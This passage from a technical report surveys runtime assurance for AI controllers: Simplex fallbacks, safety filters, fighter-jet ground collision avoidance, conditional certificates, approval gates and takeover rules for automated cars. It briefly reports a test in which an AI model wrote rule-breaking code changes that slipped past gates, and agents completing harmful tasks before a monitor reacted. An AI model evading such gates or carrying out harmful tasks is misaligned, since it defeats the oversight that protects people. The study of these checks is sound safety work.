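The recoverable set *R* contains every state from which the fallback, if it acts immediately, can keep the system within its safety limits. The set depends on the fallback as well as the situation, so better brakes make it larger. The AI may keep control only if every state the system could reach before the fallback takes effect is in *R*.

Suppose an AI drives a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and the fallback is full braking at *b* = 5 m/s². Braking from speed *v* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*b*), so the recoverable set is

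*R* = { (gap, *v*) : gap ≥ *v*²/(2*b*) }

At 20 m/s, the edge of *R* is at 40 m. But if half a second passes before the brakes take hold, the car covers another 10 m, so the decision module has to switch at 50 m. If it waits until 40 m, the car hits the obstacle at 36 km/h, even though the fallback works perfectly. If the AI is also accelerating at 2 m/s² during that half-second, the switch has to come at 54 m.

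A common objection to Simplex is that the conditions that make the AI fail may also make the fallback less effective. Fog or snow, for instance, can both impair the camera and reduce the car's grip on the road. The table shows what happens if engineers calculate the switching point for a dry road but the road is not dry.

| Road | Braking | Gap at which control must switch | Impact speed if it switches at 50 m |
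|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 5 m/s² | 50 m | No impact |
| Wet | 3 m/s² | 77 m | 46 km/h |
| Icy | 1 m/s² | 210 m | 64 km/h |

The monitor therefore has to track the fallback's condition too. If it always assumed the worst road, the AI would have to give up control 210 m from every obstacle, even on a dry day. Trapp makes this criticism of responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of formulas for safe distances between vehicles. With a single fixed value for maximum braking, the formulas require either too much distance on dry roads or too little on snow. Trapp recommends safeguards that adjust the value to current conditions, which allows shorter distances on dry roads but makes safety depend on recognising ice.

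Capping the speed helps without such precision. At 10 m/s, the car needs 55 m to stop on ice, about the same as at 20 m/s on a dry road. A speed cap therefore lets the fallback recover from more situations.

Some faults affect both the AI and its fallback because they share a design or a sensor. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary redundancy, such as running several copies of a component, is still vulnerable to correlated faults, which are common in learned components. The usual remedy is a fallback that uses a different kind of algorithm or sensor.

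### A test on simulated traffic lights

Wheatman and colleagues tested their system on a simulated two-by-two grid of junctions, with a fixed timer as the fallback. They trained the AI to control the lights while 500 vehicles an hour entered on each of eight roads, and in those conditions it did about 10% better than the timer. They then found that it did badly when seven of the eight roads carried only 100 vehicles an hour. This surprised them because the new traffic pattern differed from the training pattern only in having fewer cars.

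One monitor measured the average speed of all cars. A second used recent traffic to simulate the next 100 seconds and predict whether the speed would fall. The fallback took over if the measured or predicted speed fell below 4 m/s. The AI regained control only when both speeds were above 5 m/s and the fallback had been active for at least 60 seconds. The higher threshold for returning control provided hysteresis. The table gives the average speeds in m/s for a run with about 17 minutes of normal traffic, 5 minutes of the unusual pattern and another 20 minutes of normal traffic.

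| Controller | First normal period | Unusual pattern | Second normal period | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer only | 5.61 | 5.90 | 5.63 | 5.65 |
| AI only | 6.23 | 3.42 | 5.47 | 5.53 |
| AI with speed monitor | 6.23 | 4.66 | 5.64 | 5.76 |
| AI with both monitors | 6.23 | 5.06 | 5.91 | 5.94 |

Without a monitor, the AI was worse overall than the timer because the jams it caused took a long time to clear. With both monitors, the system was better overall than either controller alone, although it was still slower than the timer during the unusual pattern. Predicting the problem helped because the timer took over earlier. The size of the benefit depends on how often unusual traffic occurs, and the researchers chose a pattern they knew the AI would fail on. The test measured average speed, so it shows how switching protects performance but gives little evidence about whether it prevents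 accidents.

In the first normal period, the timer's average speed was 10% lower than the AI's, so a monitor that kept the timer in charge all day would have lost the AI's whole advantage. Some variants of Simplex try to reduce the loss from unnecessary switches. *Synergistic Simplex* mentions one called Neural Simplex, in which the fallback sends limited information to the AI controller so that control switches less often.

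Wheatman and colleagues say their approach requires that a safe or at least acceptable alternative exists and that no single decision can cause total failure. They think the second condition probably rules out self-driving cars. A decision module can relax this condition by checking each command before it takes effect, as in the braking example, but the module then needs a reliable model of what the command will do.

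### Filters that adjust a command

Switching replaces the AI's command entirely, while a safety filter changes it only as much as necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial on both approaches, calls this kind of filter an active set invariance filter. In its simplest form, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

choose *u* to minimise (*u* − *u*(AI))², subject to the next state being in *R*

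Here *u*(AI) is the command the AI proposes and *u* is the command the machine receives. If the AI's command is safe, the two are equal.

Suppose the car from the braking example is 52 m from the obstacle on a dry road, still at 20 m/s, and the AI wants to accelerate at 2 m/s². That would require a gap of 54 m. Simplex would hand control to the fallback, which would brake hard. A filter would look for the highest acceleration *a* that satisfies

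52 − (10 + 0.125*a*) ≥ (20 + 0.5*a*)²/10

The left side is the gap remaining after half a second, and the right side is the braking distance at the new speed. The solution is about 0.9 m/s², so the car speeds up a little less than the AI proposed and the passengers barely notice. At 50 m, the filter would allow no acceleration.

A filter needs an accurate model to give a smooth ride, because it may let the machine operate at the edge of *R*, where a small error in the assumed grip matters. It also needs commands that it can adjust gradually. A filter can reduce an acceleration of 2 to 0.9, but there is nothing between "pass" and "reject", so the weld station can only use switching.

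A filter can keep every manoeuvre safe and still let the mission fail, for example if a delivery vehicle takes so many detours that its battery runs out. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing filters mostly check whether a manoeuvre avoids collisions, stays within road boundaries and is possible. It proposes also checking whether each high-level command leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

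### Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service on US Air Force F-16s since late 2014, has the longest public record of any runtime assurance system discussed here. It overrides a human pilot, so its record is evidence that the switching mechanism works, but it does not show how well the mechanism would work with a learned controller.

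Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness in a tight turn, become disoriented or fixed their attention on a target. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The Auto GCAS system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not respond to a prompt, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a 5 g climb and then returns control. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* classes it as an "implicit" Simplex design, which works out from the current state whether the recovery manoeuvre would still succeed, instead of calculating every recoverable state in advance.

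The rule against nuisance activations is part of the requirements, which Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, lists in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not put the aircraft or pilot in danger or exceed their limits.
2. **Do not interfere.** Pilots must be able to fly low, fight and fly in close formation, and the system should act only when it has to.
3. **Prevent collisions.**

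Preventing collisions comes last because an unnecessary takeover can cause an accident. Rushby calls false alarms a danger as well as a nuisance. For example, a sudden 5 g climb could endanger aircraft flying in close formation. Pilots can also override the system, and they would probably do so more often if it kept interrupting them. The system therefore waits until the last instant to take over, which leaves little room for errors in position or terrain data. The prediction and the recovery both rely on those data, so a wrong map could make both fail.

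By autumn 2010, testers had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and representative, the true failure rate is below 0.18% with 95% confidence. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots in service. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) had earlier counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest save in July 2020.

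What counts as a save is disputed. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet*, the Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 incidents as saves, while Lockheed Martin counts only one of them. In one of the disputed cases, the system sounded an alert and the pilot recovered without further help. The F-22 version is cruder than the others because it uses a minimum altitude set by the pilot instead of a limit that follows the terrain.

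The number of saves also doesn't measure how often the system intervened unnecessarily or failed to prevent a crash. The system worked in the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of an accident analysis with a similar gap. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis had not related accidents to flying hours. Adding those figures showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too slowly or could not react at all.

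Other air forces and services have judged the record good enough to adopt the technology. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will begin installing the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers. In December 2026, the newspaper Maariv reported in *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* that Israel's defence ministry had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to fit such a system to its F-16s.

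### Guarantees that depend on current conditions

A Simplex system has one boundary, inside which the AI has full control. Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, allow several degrees of permission. Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp developed them for systems whose components may change or join during operation. Each component carries a list of guarantees that engineers approved in advance, with the conditions under which each one holds. The running system checks these conditions and uses the best guarantee that is still valid.

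For example, a factory vehicle might detect people with an AI camera and a laser scanner, and brake at 2 m/s² after a half-second delay.

| Conditions that hold now | Approved guarantee | Permitted speed | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good light, clean lens, camera and scanner healthy | Detects a person at 15 m | 6 m/s | 12 m |
| Scanner healthy | Detects a person at 4 m | 3 m/s | 3.75 m |
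| Neither | None | Stop | – |

If the lens gets dirty, the camera's guarantee no longer holds and the vehicle slows to half speed without waiting for anyone to assess the risk. The braking controller needs only the new detection distance, which has dropped from 15 m to 4 m, and not the cause of the drop.

Trapp calls the same principle runtime contracts and gives the example of a car driving into a cold, foggy valley. The temperature drop disrupts the sensor that measures how fast the car is turning, so the system replaces its reading with a lower-quality estimate. Every component that uses this value must then check whether its own guarantee still holds, and may have to change its algorithm or settings. Trapp stresses that engineers decide beforehand which risks are acceptable, and the system only applies their rules. A certificate is only as reliable as the checks on its conditions, so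 if no sensor detects a dirty lens, the vehicle would keep driving at 6 m/s.

### Requiring proof for each output

Permission can also depend on the individual output. Under certified control, the AI has to supply evidence, called a certificate, for each answer, and the answer takes effect only if a conventional program accepts the evidence. This certificate concerns a single answer, unlike a ConSert, which covers a component's guarantees.

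*Certified control for train sign classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2025) tested the idea on signs in a German shunting yard, where engines move freight wagons. The signs for "stop" and "track free" differ mainly in the angle of two similar shapes. A neural network finds a sign in the camera image and produces a certificate containing the image, the sign's location and the network's classification. The checker cuts out the sign, traces the outlines in it and looks for two shapes of similar size at the angle expected for the claimed sign. The check uses standard image-processing methods and takes about 0.7 milliseconds.

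For the evaluation, the researchers pasted altered pictures of signs onto video frames from trains. This produced 45,472 images with 74,935 signs, many of them deliberately blurred, darkened or noisy. They tested three sizes of the same type of network.

| Network | Correct detections without check | Correct detections with check | False detections without check | False detections with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
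| Smallest | 40,563 | 32,902 | 17,440 | 1 |
| Middle | 49,052 | 39,843 | 3,044 | 1 |
| Largest | 41,598 | 37,793 | 10,135 | 0 |

The check removed all but two of more than 30,000 false detections, but it also rejected between 9% and 19% of the correct ones. An engine waits unnecessarily if the checker rejects a genuine "track free" sign, but it may lose its only warning if the checker rejects a genuine "stop". A railway could avoid losing stop warnings this way by requiring certificates only for signs that permit movement.

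The check can't help with signs the network never detected, because there is no answer to check. Roßbach and Leuschel suggest using a map of the yard, though they did not include this measure in their study. If the map shows a sign the network has not found, the engine can brake or respond as it would to a stop sign. They also had not yet formally verified the checker, and its results on artificial images may not carry over to a real yard, where dirt or branches could hide part of a sign.

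### Adapting a controller outside its ODD

All these methods restrict the AI to conditions that engineers anticipated. In *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026) ask whether a system that has left its ODD can keep operating by working out at runtime which situations it now has to avoid. They tested their method, SAVE, on a simplified model of an autonomous ship.

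The model describes each situation by the density of two types of crewed vessel and the time to a possible collision. Engineers use test data to estimate how likely the ship is to move from one situation to another, or into a failure. Once the ship is in service, SAVE updates these probabilities and calculates the chance of a failure within the next 50 situations. If the chance exceeds a limit, SAVE excludes the situation that exceeds it by the most. It repeats the calculation and excludes further situations, up to four in the experiment, until the ship meets its requirements. At sea, excluding a situation means making a crash stop, an emergency manoeuvre to avoid a collision.

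The researchers created 20 variants in which random changes to the probabilities, representing events such as faster vessels, caused the ship to violate a requirement under a fixed controller. SAVE found a set of exclusions that removed the violations in 14 of them. In the other six, it could not bring the risk of a near-collision below the limit.

Those limits were very lenient. The chance of a near-collision within 50 situations had to be below 95%, and the chance of having too little time to react had to be below 99%. If the risk is constant, a 95% chance over 50 situations is about 5.8% in each one. A ship that met this requirement would still be far too dangerous to operate. The 14 successes therefore show that the calculation can find a set of exclusions that meets the limits, but not that the resulting ship is safe.

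The model also leaves out the risks of stopping. When SAVE excludes a situation, it removes every transition out of it, including those that lead to a failure, so a stopped ship can never collide in the model. A real ship takes time to stop and can then drift into the path of another vessel. Vázquez and colleagues plan to add crash stops and other safety mechanisms to a more complete simulation from an industrial partner. They could then test whether a stopped ship in heavy traffic is safer than one that keeps moving.

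## Whether a change of colour alters permission or only attention

In a Simplex system, the AI stops controlling the system as soon as the monitor trips, even if nobody is watching. An amber light that only calls for more rechecks leaves the AI's permissions unchanged. Published schemes often describe both as a lower "level" of autonomy, but the two differ in what happens when the light turns amber and nobody responds. If the AI can still do everything it could do under green, the scheme changes only supervision.

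Signals sometimes go unanswered. An inspector may be on a break or busy at another station, and during the San Francisco power cut Waymo's agents could not keep up with requests from the company's cars.

The test needs one more symbol beside *A*(*m*) and *H*(*m*). Let *A*₀(*m*) be the part of the AI scope that takes effect without anyone's acceptance. A scheme changes only supervision if *A*₀(amber) is the same as *A*₀(green), which at the weld station is {pass, reject}. Three possible amber rules compare as follows:

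| Amber rule | *A*(amber) | *A*₀(amber) |
|---|---|---|
| An inspector rechecks half of the passed parts afterwards | {pass, reject} | {pass, reject} |
| An inspector must accept each "pass" before the part moves | {pass, reject} | {reject} |
| The AI may not pass parts | {reject} | {reject} |

The middle rule is an approval gate. It leaves *A* unchanged, so it looks like closer supervision while an inspector is at the bench, but it shrinks *A*₀ as much as the ban in the last row does. A recheck after the part has moved on doesn't shrink *A*₀, because the part goes to assembly whether or not the recheck happens.

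### When the approval does not come

A gate restricts the AI only if silence counts as refusal. If a plant adds a timeout to its gate, so that parts pass automatically after ten minutes without an answer, it has moved from approval to veto, which is level five to level six on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The inspector's screen might not change, but amber mode now only delays the AI unless the inspector objects.

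Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, rules out such timeouts. The paper proposes a "runtime assurance contract" for AI agents whose actions could affect health, legal rights or physical safety. An action takes effect only if

permit = [the next step is "act"] × *g*₁ × *g*₂ × … × *g*ₙ

equals 1. The square bracket is 1 if the agent's rules have selected "act" as the next step, and each *g* is 1 if a required condition holds and 0 if it fails or its status is unknown. As under the worst-value rule for traffic lights, one failure is enough to block the action.

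One of these conditions is that a qualified reviewer can answer before a deadline. For example, an agent preparing a medication order must refresh an outdated medication list and then get a clinician's approval. If the clinician's queue is full or the deadline passes, the agent must defer or stop. The approval lapses if the order, the patient's data or the rules change before the agent acts.

The evidence for the reviewer rule is thin. In 18 hand-written sequences of events, the full contract gave the intended result every time, while a variant that assumed a reviewer was always available got two wrong. A later simulation of 72 attempts to merge code included no case where the agent had to defer because no reviewer was free.

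A gate also blocks only what its detectors pick up. Zabolotnii asked an AI model that had not seen the gates to write code changes that broke the rules. The gates let through 16 of the 62 changes they should have covered.

The no-response test covers people who are absent but not those who are inattentive. The testers in Anthropic's experiment with coding agents were present and still approved most of the dangerous commands.

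### Search drones that ask first

DroneResponse, a project at the University of Notre Dame, uses several small drones at once to search for people in emergencies, for instance along a river. The drones normally act on their own while an operator supervises. Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems*, proposed that a drone should give up some of this independence when its vision model becomes unreliable. The model counts as unreliable if its uncertainty exceeds a limit, or if its training data cover the current conditions too poorly. Three rules then apply when a drone may have spotted a victim:

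- If confidence is above the detection threshold and the model is reliable, the drone starts tracking the person and notifies the operator.
- If confidence is above the threshold but the model is unreliable, the drone raises a high-priority alert and asks permission to start tracking.
- If confidence is somewhat below the threshold, the drone raises a low-priority alert and carries on with what it was doing.

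In one example, a drone spots a possible victim with a confidence of 0.43, just above a threshold of 0.4. On a clear day it would start tracking at once. But it is snowing, and the training images contain too little snow, so the drone has to ask the operator, who can confirm the sighting, reject it or request more pictures. Snow removes "start tracking" from *A*₀, so the scheme changes what the drone may do.

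The exception is when several drones raise alerts at once and the operator can't handle them all. The system then ranks the alerts, and the remaining drones act autonomously until the operator can review their decisions. This replaces approval before the action with review afterwards, just when the operator has the least time to check. It may still be better in a rescue, because a person in a river drifts away while the drone waits. Abraham and colleagues set no deadline for the operator's answer, and they limit the proposal mainly to tasks in which people have time to react.

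An earlier paper from the project, *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020), describes a default that depends on the stakes. When a drone's battery runs low, the system first alerts the operator and eventually orders the drone home automatically. The alert only draws the operator's attention, whereas the order ends the search even if nobody has responded. But if the drone has found a victim and no other help is nearby, the system cancels the automatic return. The drone stays until its battery fails, then lands in the water and serves as a beacon. The operator can overrule this and send it home.

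*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) models a stricter gate, in which one operator supervises a fleet of search drones and a drone that is highly confident it has found a target stops and waits for the operator. Suppose ten drones each raise an alert after every ten minutes of flight, and each alert takes two minutes to handle. The operator can handle at most 30 alerts an hour, which allows the fleet 300 minutes of flight. Ten drones could fly for 600 minutes in that time, so on average at least half of the fleet is waiting. The gate does not cover dismissals, so a drone dismisses a weak sighting itself if further scanning does not strengthen it.

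Abraham and colleagues had built parts of their scheme, such as a weather classifier, but had not integrated it into the drones or tested its thresholds. The project has continued, and *Interactive Human-Drone Partnerships in Emergency Response Scenarios* (Cleland-Huang and Scheirer, 2025) describes onboard software that configures missions as they unfold and a vision model trained to find a seven-foot plane lost in a cornfield. This work is a practical advance in searching, but it does not test whether asking permission in poor conditions leads to better rescues.

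### Gears as permissions

*Managed Autonomy at Runtime* (Ramaswamy and Wang, 2026) separates permission from governance more explicitly. Each agent, a robot or a software program, operates in one of five "gears", which act as permissions for individual actions. The gears are abbreviated obs, sug, plan, exec and int, and the first four appear to stand for observing, suggesting, planning and executing. Above the gears are four governance states (stable, meta, assisted and regulated), and the system selects one using evidence it gathers while running. The underlying theory, set out in *Intelligence as Managed Autonomy*, is that an agent should detect when it is becoming unreliable, suspend its reasoning, try to recover and finally surrender control.

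This arrangement makes the no-response test easy to apply, at least in principle. A robot whose gear permits only suggestions cannot move a part, however long it goes without a human response. If the governance state changes but the gear does not, the robot keeps the same permissions.

Ramaswamy and Wang tested the scheme on 10,000 simulated episodes of an assembly cell with three robot arms. They based the size of the faults on measurements of robot arm accuracy from NIST, the US standards institute. The system detected 99.6% of anomalies, compared with 2.1% for a single-agent baseline. That baseline is easy to beat, and detection only triggers a change of operating mode. They also prove that the robots will not collide under stated assumptions, which a real cell would have to meet.

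### A gate that reacts to unanswered prompts

Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, propose a gate with two signals. "Surprise" means that something has happened outside the outcomes engineers anticipated. "Regret" estimates whether another available action would have been safer. The gate calculates regret from the way people respond to the system:

regret = min(1, *P* × *S* / *T*), with *P* = 0.1 × e^(0.15*n*)

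Here *n* is the number of recent prompts, *S* rises with slow answers, refusals and abandoned interactions, and *T* is a "trust buffer" that starts at 1 and shrinks as regret accumulates.

In an example from elderly care, unanswered prompts push the system towards a stricter mode. The resident takes 15 seconds instead of 5 to acknowledge a medication reminder, which together with some refusals gives *S* = 1.58. After two unanswered prompts, with *T* at 0.8, regret is 0.27 and the system carries on. After five, with *T* at 0.6, regret is 0.56. If *T* stayed at 0.6, regret would rise to 0.65 after a sixth unanswered prompt and 0.87 after an eighth.

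The system's response depends on the range. Below 0.4, it continues and at most logs the anomaly. Between 0.4 and 0.6, it may slow down, gather more data or notify a person without waiting for an answer. From 0.6, it interrupts its task or switches to a fail-safe configuration. Above a second, critical threshold, it hands over to a person or an emergency service. The middle range can therefore alter permission or only attention, because slowing down narrows the AI's scope, while a notification leaves it intact if nobody reads it.

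The labels also change meaning between the general scheme and its application. In the general list, the seventh of eight tactics is a switch to a fail-safe configuration, which takes effect without anyone's help. In the elderly care version, the same tactic is a request for a caregiver to intervene, so unlike the fail-safe switch, it may not protect the resident if no caregiver comes.

In 100 simulated runs with a frozen sensor, the full gate always avoided what Almohammadi and colleagues call "trust bankruptcy", while a version that relied on surprise alone failed in 96%. That version depended on the frozen sensor, so the comparison favours a gate with a second source of information. The researchers also applied the gate retrospectively to recorded runs of AI agents on 208 harmful tasks. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of blocked tasks rose from 175 to 189. For five of the seven models,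 the gate made almost no difference, because they carried out the harmful tasks before regret reached the threshold. The gate needs several interactions to build up evidence, so it cannot stop an action that does its damage in one step.

### A mining assistant with levels for each scenario

*Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla, 2026) describes an AI system for the control rooms of open-pit mines. The system has three levels of autonomy. At the suggestion level, it proposes actions and a dispatcher decides. At the approval level, it acts once a dispatcher approves the action. At the automatic level, it may carry out a limited set of reversible actions that people have authorised in advance. The mine can choose a level for each type of scenario and for each of the system's agents. For example, it might let the system reorder a report automatically but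 require approval to reroute trucks.

The three levels differ in *A*₀, so moving between them changes permission. But the paper presents the levels as settings and describes no monitor that changes them when conditions worsen. In the terms of Bernabei and Costantino's review, the system is adaptable but not adaptive. If an unusual storm makes its data unreliable, the system keeps the same permissions until someone changes the setting.

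Guerin and colleagues also suggest how accurate the system should be before a mine uses each level. For approval, they propose 90% success on tasks and 85% correctness in the steps leading to the answer. Below about 85%, they argue, dispatchers would have to reconstruct the reasoning themselves, and approval would save no time. They have not yet checked these working values with mine staff.

The prototype is running in a test environment at a site of the mining company Eramet. Between April and June 2026 it handled several dozen queries, with computing costs totalling $19.63. The four queries described in detail were for performance reviews, a trend analysis and a diagnosis, and each took 70 to 130 seconds. The design includes independent safety rules, but they are not yet active, so protection against dangerous actions depends on choosing the right level. The test shows that the software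 runs, but not how well its permissions work when something goes wrong.

### The schemes compared

Few of these schemes are in regular use. Waymo's remote assistance operates every day, and the mining assistant is a prototype on a real site. The others are guidance, proposals or simulations.

| Scheme | Status | Trigger | Effect on AI scope | Effect on supervision | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
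| Waymo's remote assistance | In service | Car meets an ambiguous situation | None in most cases | An agent answers the car's question | Some cars carry on, others wait and may block traffic |
| Mining assistant, Guerin and colleagues | Prototype on site | Staff choose a level for each scenario and agent | From no action to reversible actions | Dispatcher decides, approves or leaves it to the AI | Proposals wait, automatic actions continue |
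| VDA's draft volume | Draft guidance | Company's own limits, or a doubtful result | Company decides | A person checks doubtful results | Depends on the company's plans |
| Trustworthy AI Posture | Tried on an office assistant | Evidence for a claim fails | None | Governance staff see the new status | AI continues |
| ClinGuard | Proposal | Near-misses, delays or odd patterns of agreement | AI needs approval, or may only draft | People review the remaining tasks | Tasks wait |
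| DroneResponse, Abraham and colleagues | Proposal, partly built | Possible victim while vision is unreliable | Drone may not start tracking alone | Operator approves first | No tracking, unless the operator is overloaded |
| Gears, Ramaswamy and Wang | Simulation | Evidence of faults | Fewer permitted actions | A separate governance state | Blocked actions stay blocked |
| Regret of 0.4 to 0.6, Almohammadi and colleagues | Simulation | Slow or missing answers, or surprise | Slower operation, or none | Person may receive a notice | AI continues, perhaps more slowly |
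| Regret of 0.6 or more, Almohammadi and colleagues | Simulation | More missing answers | Task stops or a fail-safe takes over | Person takes over at the critical threshold | Protected if the fail-safe is automatic |
| Assurance contract, Zabolotnii | Synthetic tests | A condition fails or is unknown | Action blocked | Reviewer must answer by a deadline | Action deferred or stopped |

Trustworthy AI Posture is the clearest example of a status that draws attention without changing what the system is permitted to do. Most of the proposals that remove permission use an approval gate, so the system stays safe when no reviewer is available but can't get any work done.

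### Ten thousand welds

The drawbacks of each choice are easiest to see when the number of inspectors is fixed. Suppose 100 parts in a batch of 10,000 have bad welds. In good light the AI misses 2% of these, so it passes 2 bad parts. The failing lamp raises the miss rate to 20%, so it passes 20. The inspectors have time to look at 2,000 parts and recognise 80% of the bad welds they see. For simplicity, assume that neither the AI nor the inspectors reject good parts.

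If the plant only watches more closely, the AI passes 9,920 parts and the inspectors recheck a random 2,000 of them. By the escape formula, the number of bad welds that get through is

20 × (1 − 2,000/9,920 × 0.8) ≈ 17

If the plant withdraws the AI's right to pass parts, the AI still rejects 80 bad ones, and inspectors must decide on each of the other 9,920. They get through 2,000, which contain about 4 bad welds, and wrongly pass 0.8 of them on average. An inspector passed every bad weld that escapes, but the station delivers only a fifth of its normal output.

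| Amber rule | Parts delivered | Bad parts among them | Bad parts per 1,000 delivered | If no inspector comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes parts, inspectors recheck 2,000 | 9,917 | 16.8 | 1.7 | 9,920 delivered, 20 bad |
| AI may only reject, inspectors judge 2,000 | 1,997 | 0.8 | 0.4 | None delivered |
| AI switched off, inspectors judge 2,000 | 1,984 | 4.0 | 2.0 | None delivered |

The last row shows the harm in withdrawing too much of the AI's permission. Even with a failing lamp, the AI finds 80% of bad welds, and without its rejections the inspectors deliver a higher share of bad parts than they and the AI did together. Withdrawing only the AI's permission to pass parts keeps its useful rejections.

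A plant can also require approval for only the riskiest parts. Suppose the 2,000 darkest images contain 12 of the 20 missed defects. If those parts wait for an inspector while the rest go through, about 10 bad welds escape and output stays nearly full. If no inspector comes, the station still delivers 7,920 parts, 8 of them bad.

### When closer watching is enough

Whether the 17 escapes matter depends on what happens next. Checking after the action protects people if

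time to notice the error + time to correct it < time until the harm is permanent

Closer monitoring may be all a plant needs when outputs are slow to cause harm, easy to check and possible to undo. A bad weld that sits in a warehouse for a week easily fits this description. *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It* (Panigrahi, 2026) describes factories where AI detects a failing bearing, writes a work order, requisitions the part and rearranges the schedule with no operator input. Many of these tasks also fit, since people can cancel a work order or change a schedule back. Panigrahi considers the rules for when an agent proceeds alone and when it hands back control the main unsolved problem in these deployments.

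Fast or irreversible actions do not meet the condition. In March 2018 an Uber test car with a backup driver killed a woman who was crossing the road with a bicycle. Abraham and colleagues recount that the car detected the need for emergency braking 1.3 seconds before impact, which left too little time to ask the driver for approval. The case also shows that removing an AI's permission to act can be unsafe. Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking in those circumstances to reduce erratic behaviour, and the system had no means of alerting the driver, so nobody braked in time.

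Withdrawal can also cause less dramatic harm. Zabolotnii acknowledges that systems that stop when in doubt may delay medical care, deny people a service or shut down operations. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that an unnecessary restriction may make a robot freeze in the middle of a task.

Operators also have an economic reason to prefer closer watching. In the weld example, withdrawing the right to pass parts holds back 7,920 parts and prevents 16 escapes, or about 500 parts held for every bad weld stopped. If the amber light was a false alarm and the miss rate is still 2%, about 5,000 parts are held for every bad weld stopped. If most of the monitor's alarms are false, a manager may reasonably refuse to lose most of a day's output each time the light changes. The case for refusing is weaker if the held parts can wait for a new lamp and go past the camera again, because the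 plant then loses time and storage space but few parts.

A plant can combine the two responses, as the drone with the low battery does. An amber signal would first call an inspector to recheck more parts. If nobody acknowledged it within 30 minutes, the AI would lose permission to pass parts until someone did. At 42 parts an hour, the AI would judge 21 parts in that time, and at the higher miss rate it would pass an average of 0.04 bad welds. A false alarm would cause almost no disruption as long as somebody answered it, and the AI could no longer pass parts unchecked all night when nobody was at the inspection bench.

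## How people perform when the level of automation changes

An inspector who responds to the amber light has to work out what has gone wrong before they can judge parts well. Parts at the weld station can wait on the bench while the inspector does this, but a car on a motorway keeps moving. Much of the research on handover therefore concerns drivers, and regulators have set time limits for handovers.

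### Handing a car back to its driver

In a conditionally automated car (level 3 on SAE International's scale), the system does all the driving under certain conditions. The person may do other things but has to take over when the car issues a takeover request. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for cars that keep themselves in lane at up to 130 km/h on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom.

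For an event the car knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must make the request early enough that it could still stop in time if the driver did nothing. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or bad weather, it must make the request as soon as it detects the problem. The request then follows a timetable:

| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual signal, adds a sound or vibration, and switches off screens the driver was using for other activities |
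| By 4 seconds | Escalates the warning and includes a signal the driver can feel |
| Until the driver takes over or the car starts its stopping manoeuvre | Keeps driving, possibly more slowly |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre" if the driver has not taken over |
| During that manoeuvre | Switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 m/s² |

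The driver can take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. Holding the wheel is also enough if the system confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking mainly at the road ahead. After a severe failure, the car may begin stopping immediately. If the car has stopped itself, the driver cannot reactivate the system until they restart the engine.

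At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 m in ten seconds and needs another 163 m to stop at 4 m/s². Unless it slows down earlier, it has to issue its takeover request at least 524 m before an exit where the system must hand over. The regulation requires a car at this speed to detect objects at least 150 m ahead, a distance it covers in about four seconds. The car therefore has to brake or swerve by itself when an obstacle appears suddenly, and the driver can serve as a fallback only for problems that develop more slowly.

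The car must also monitor the driver between requests. It needs two separate signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, that the driver was available within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must request a takeover. With the slowest checks the rules permit, a driver who fell asleep just after passing them could sleep for 55 seconds, or about 2 km at full speed, before the car started to stop.

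These rules have been in force since January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page that tracks the regulation, lists no change to the takeover times in its summaries of four later supplements. In July 2026 the United Nations (2026) circulated a draft regulation on automated driving systems in general, which will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) summarises a proposal to remove lane-keeping systems from the scope of the old regulation if they are approved under the new one.

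### How long drivers take

The largest meta-analysis of takeover times covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, measured the time from the request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 averages they collected ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Some comparisons within the same experiments showed large differences:

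| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
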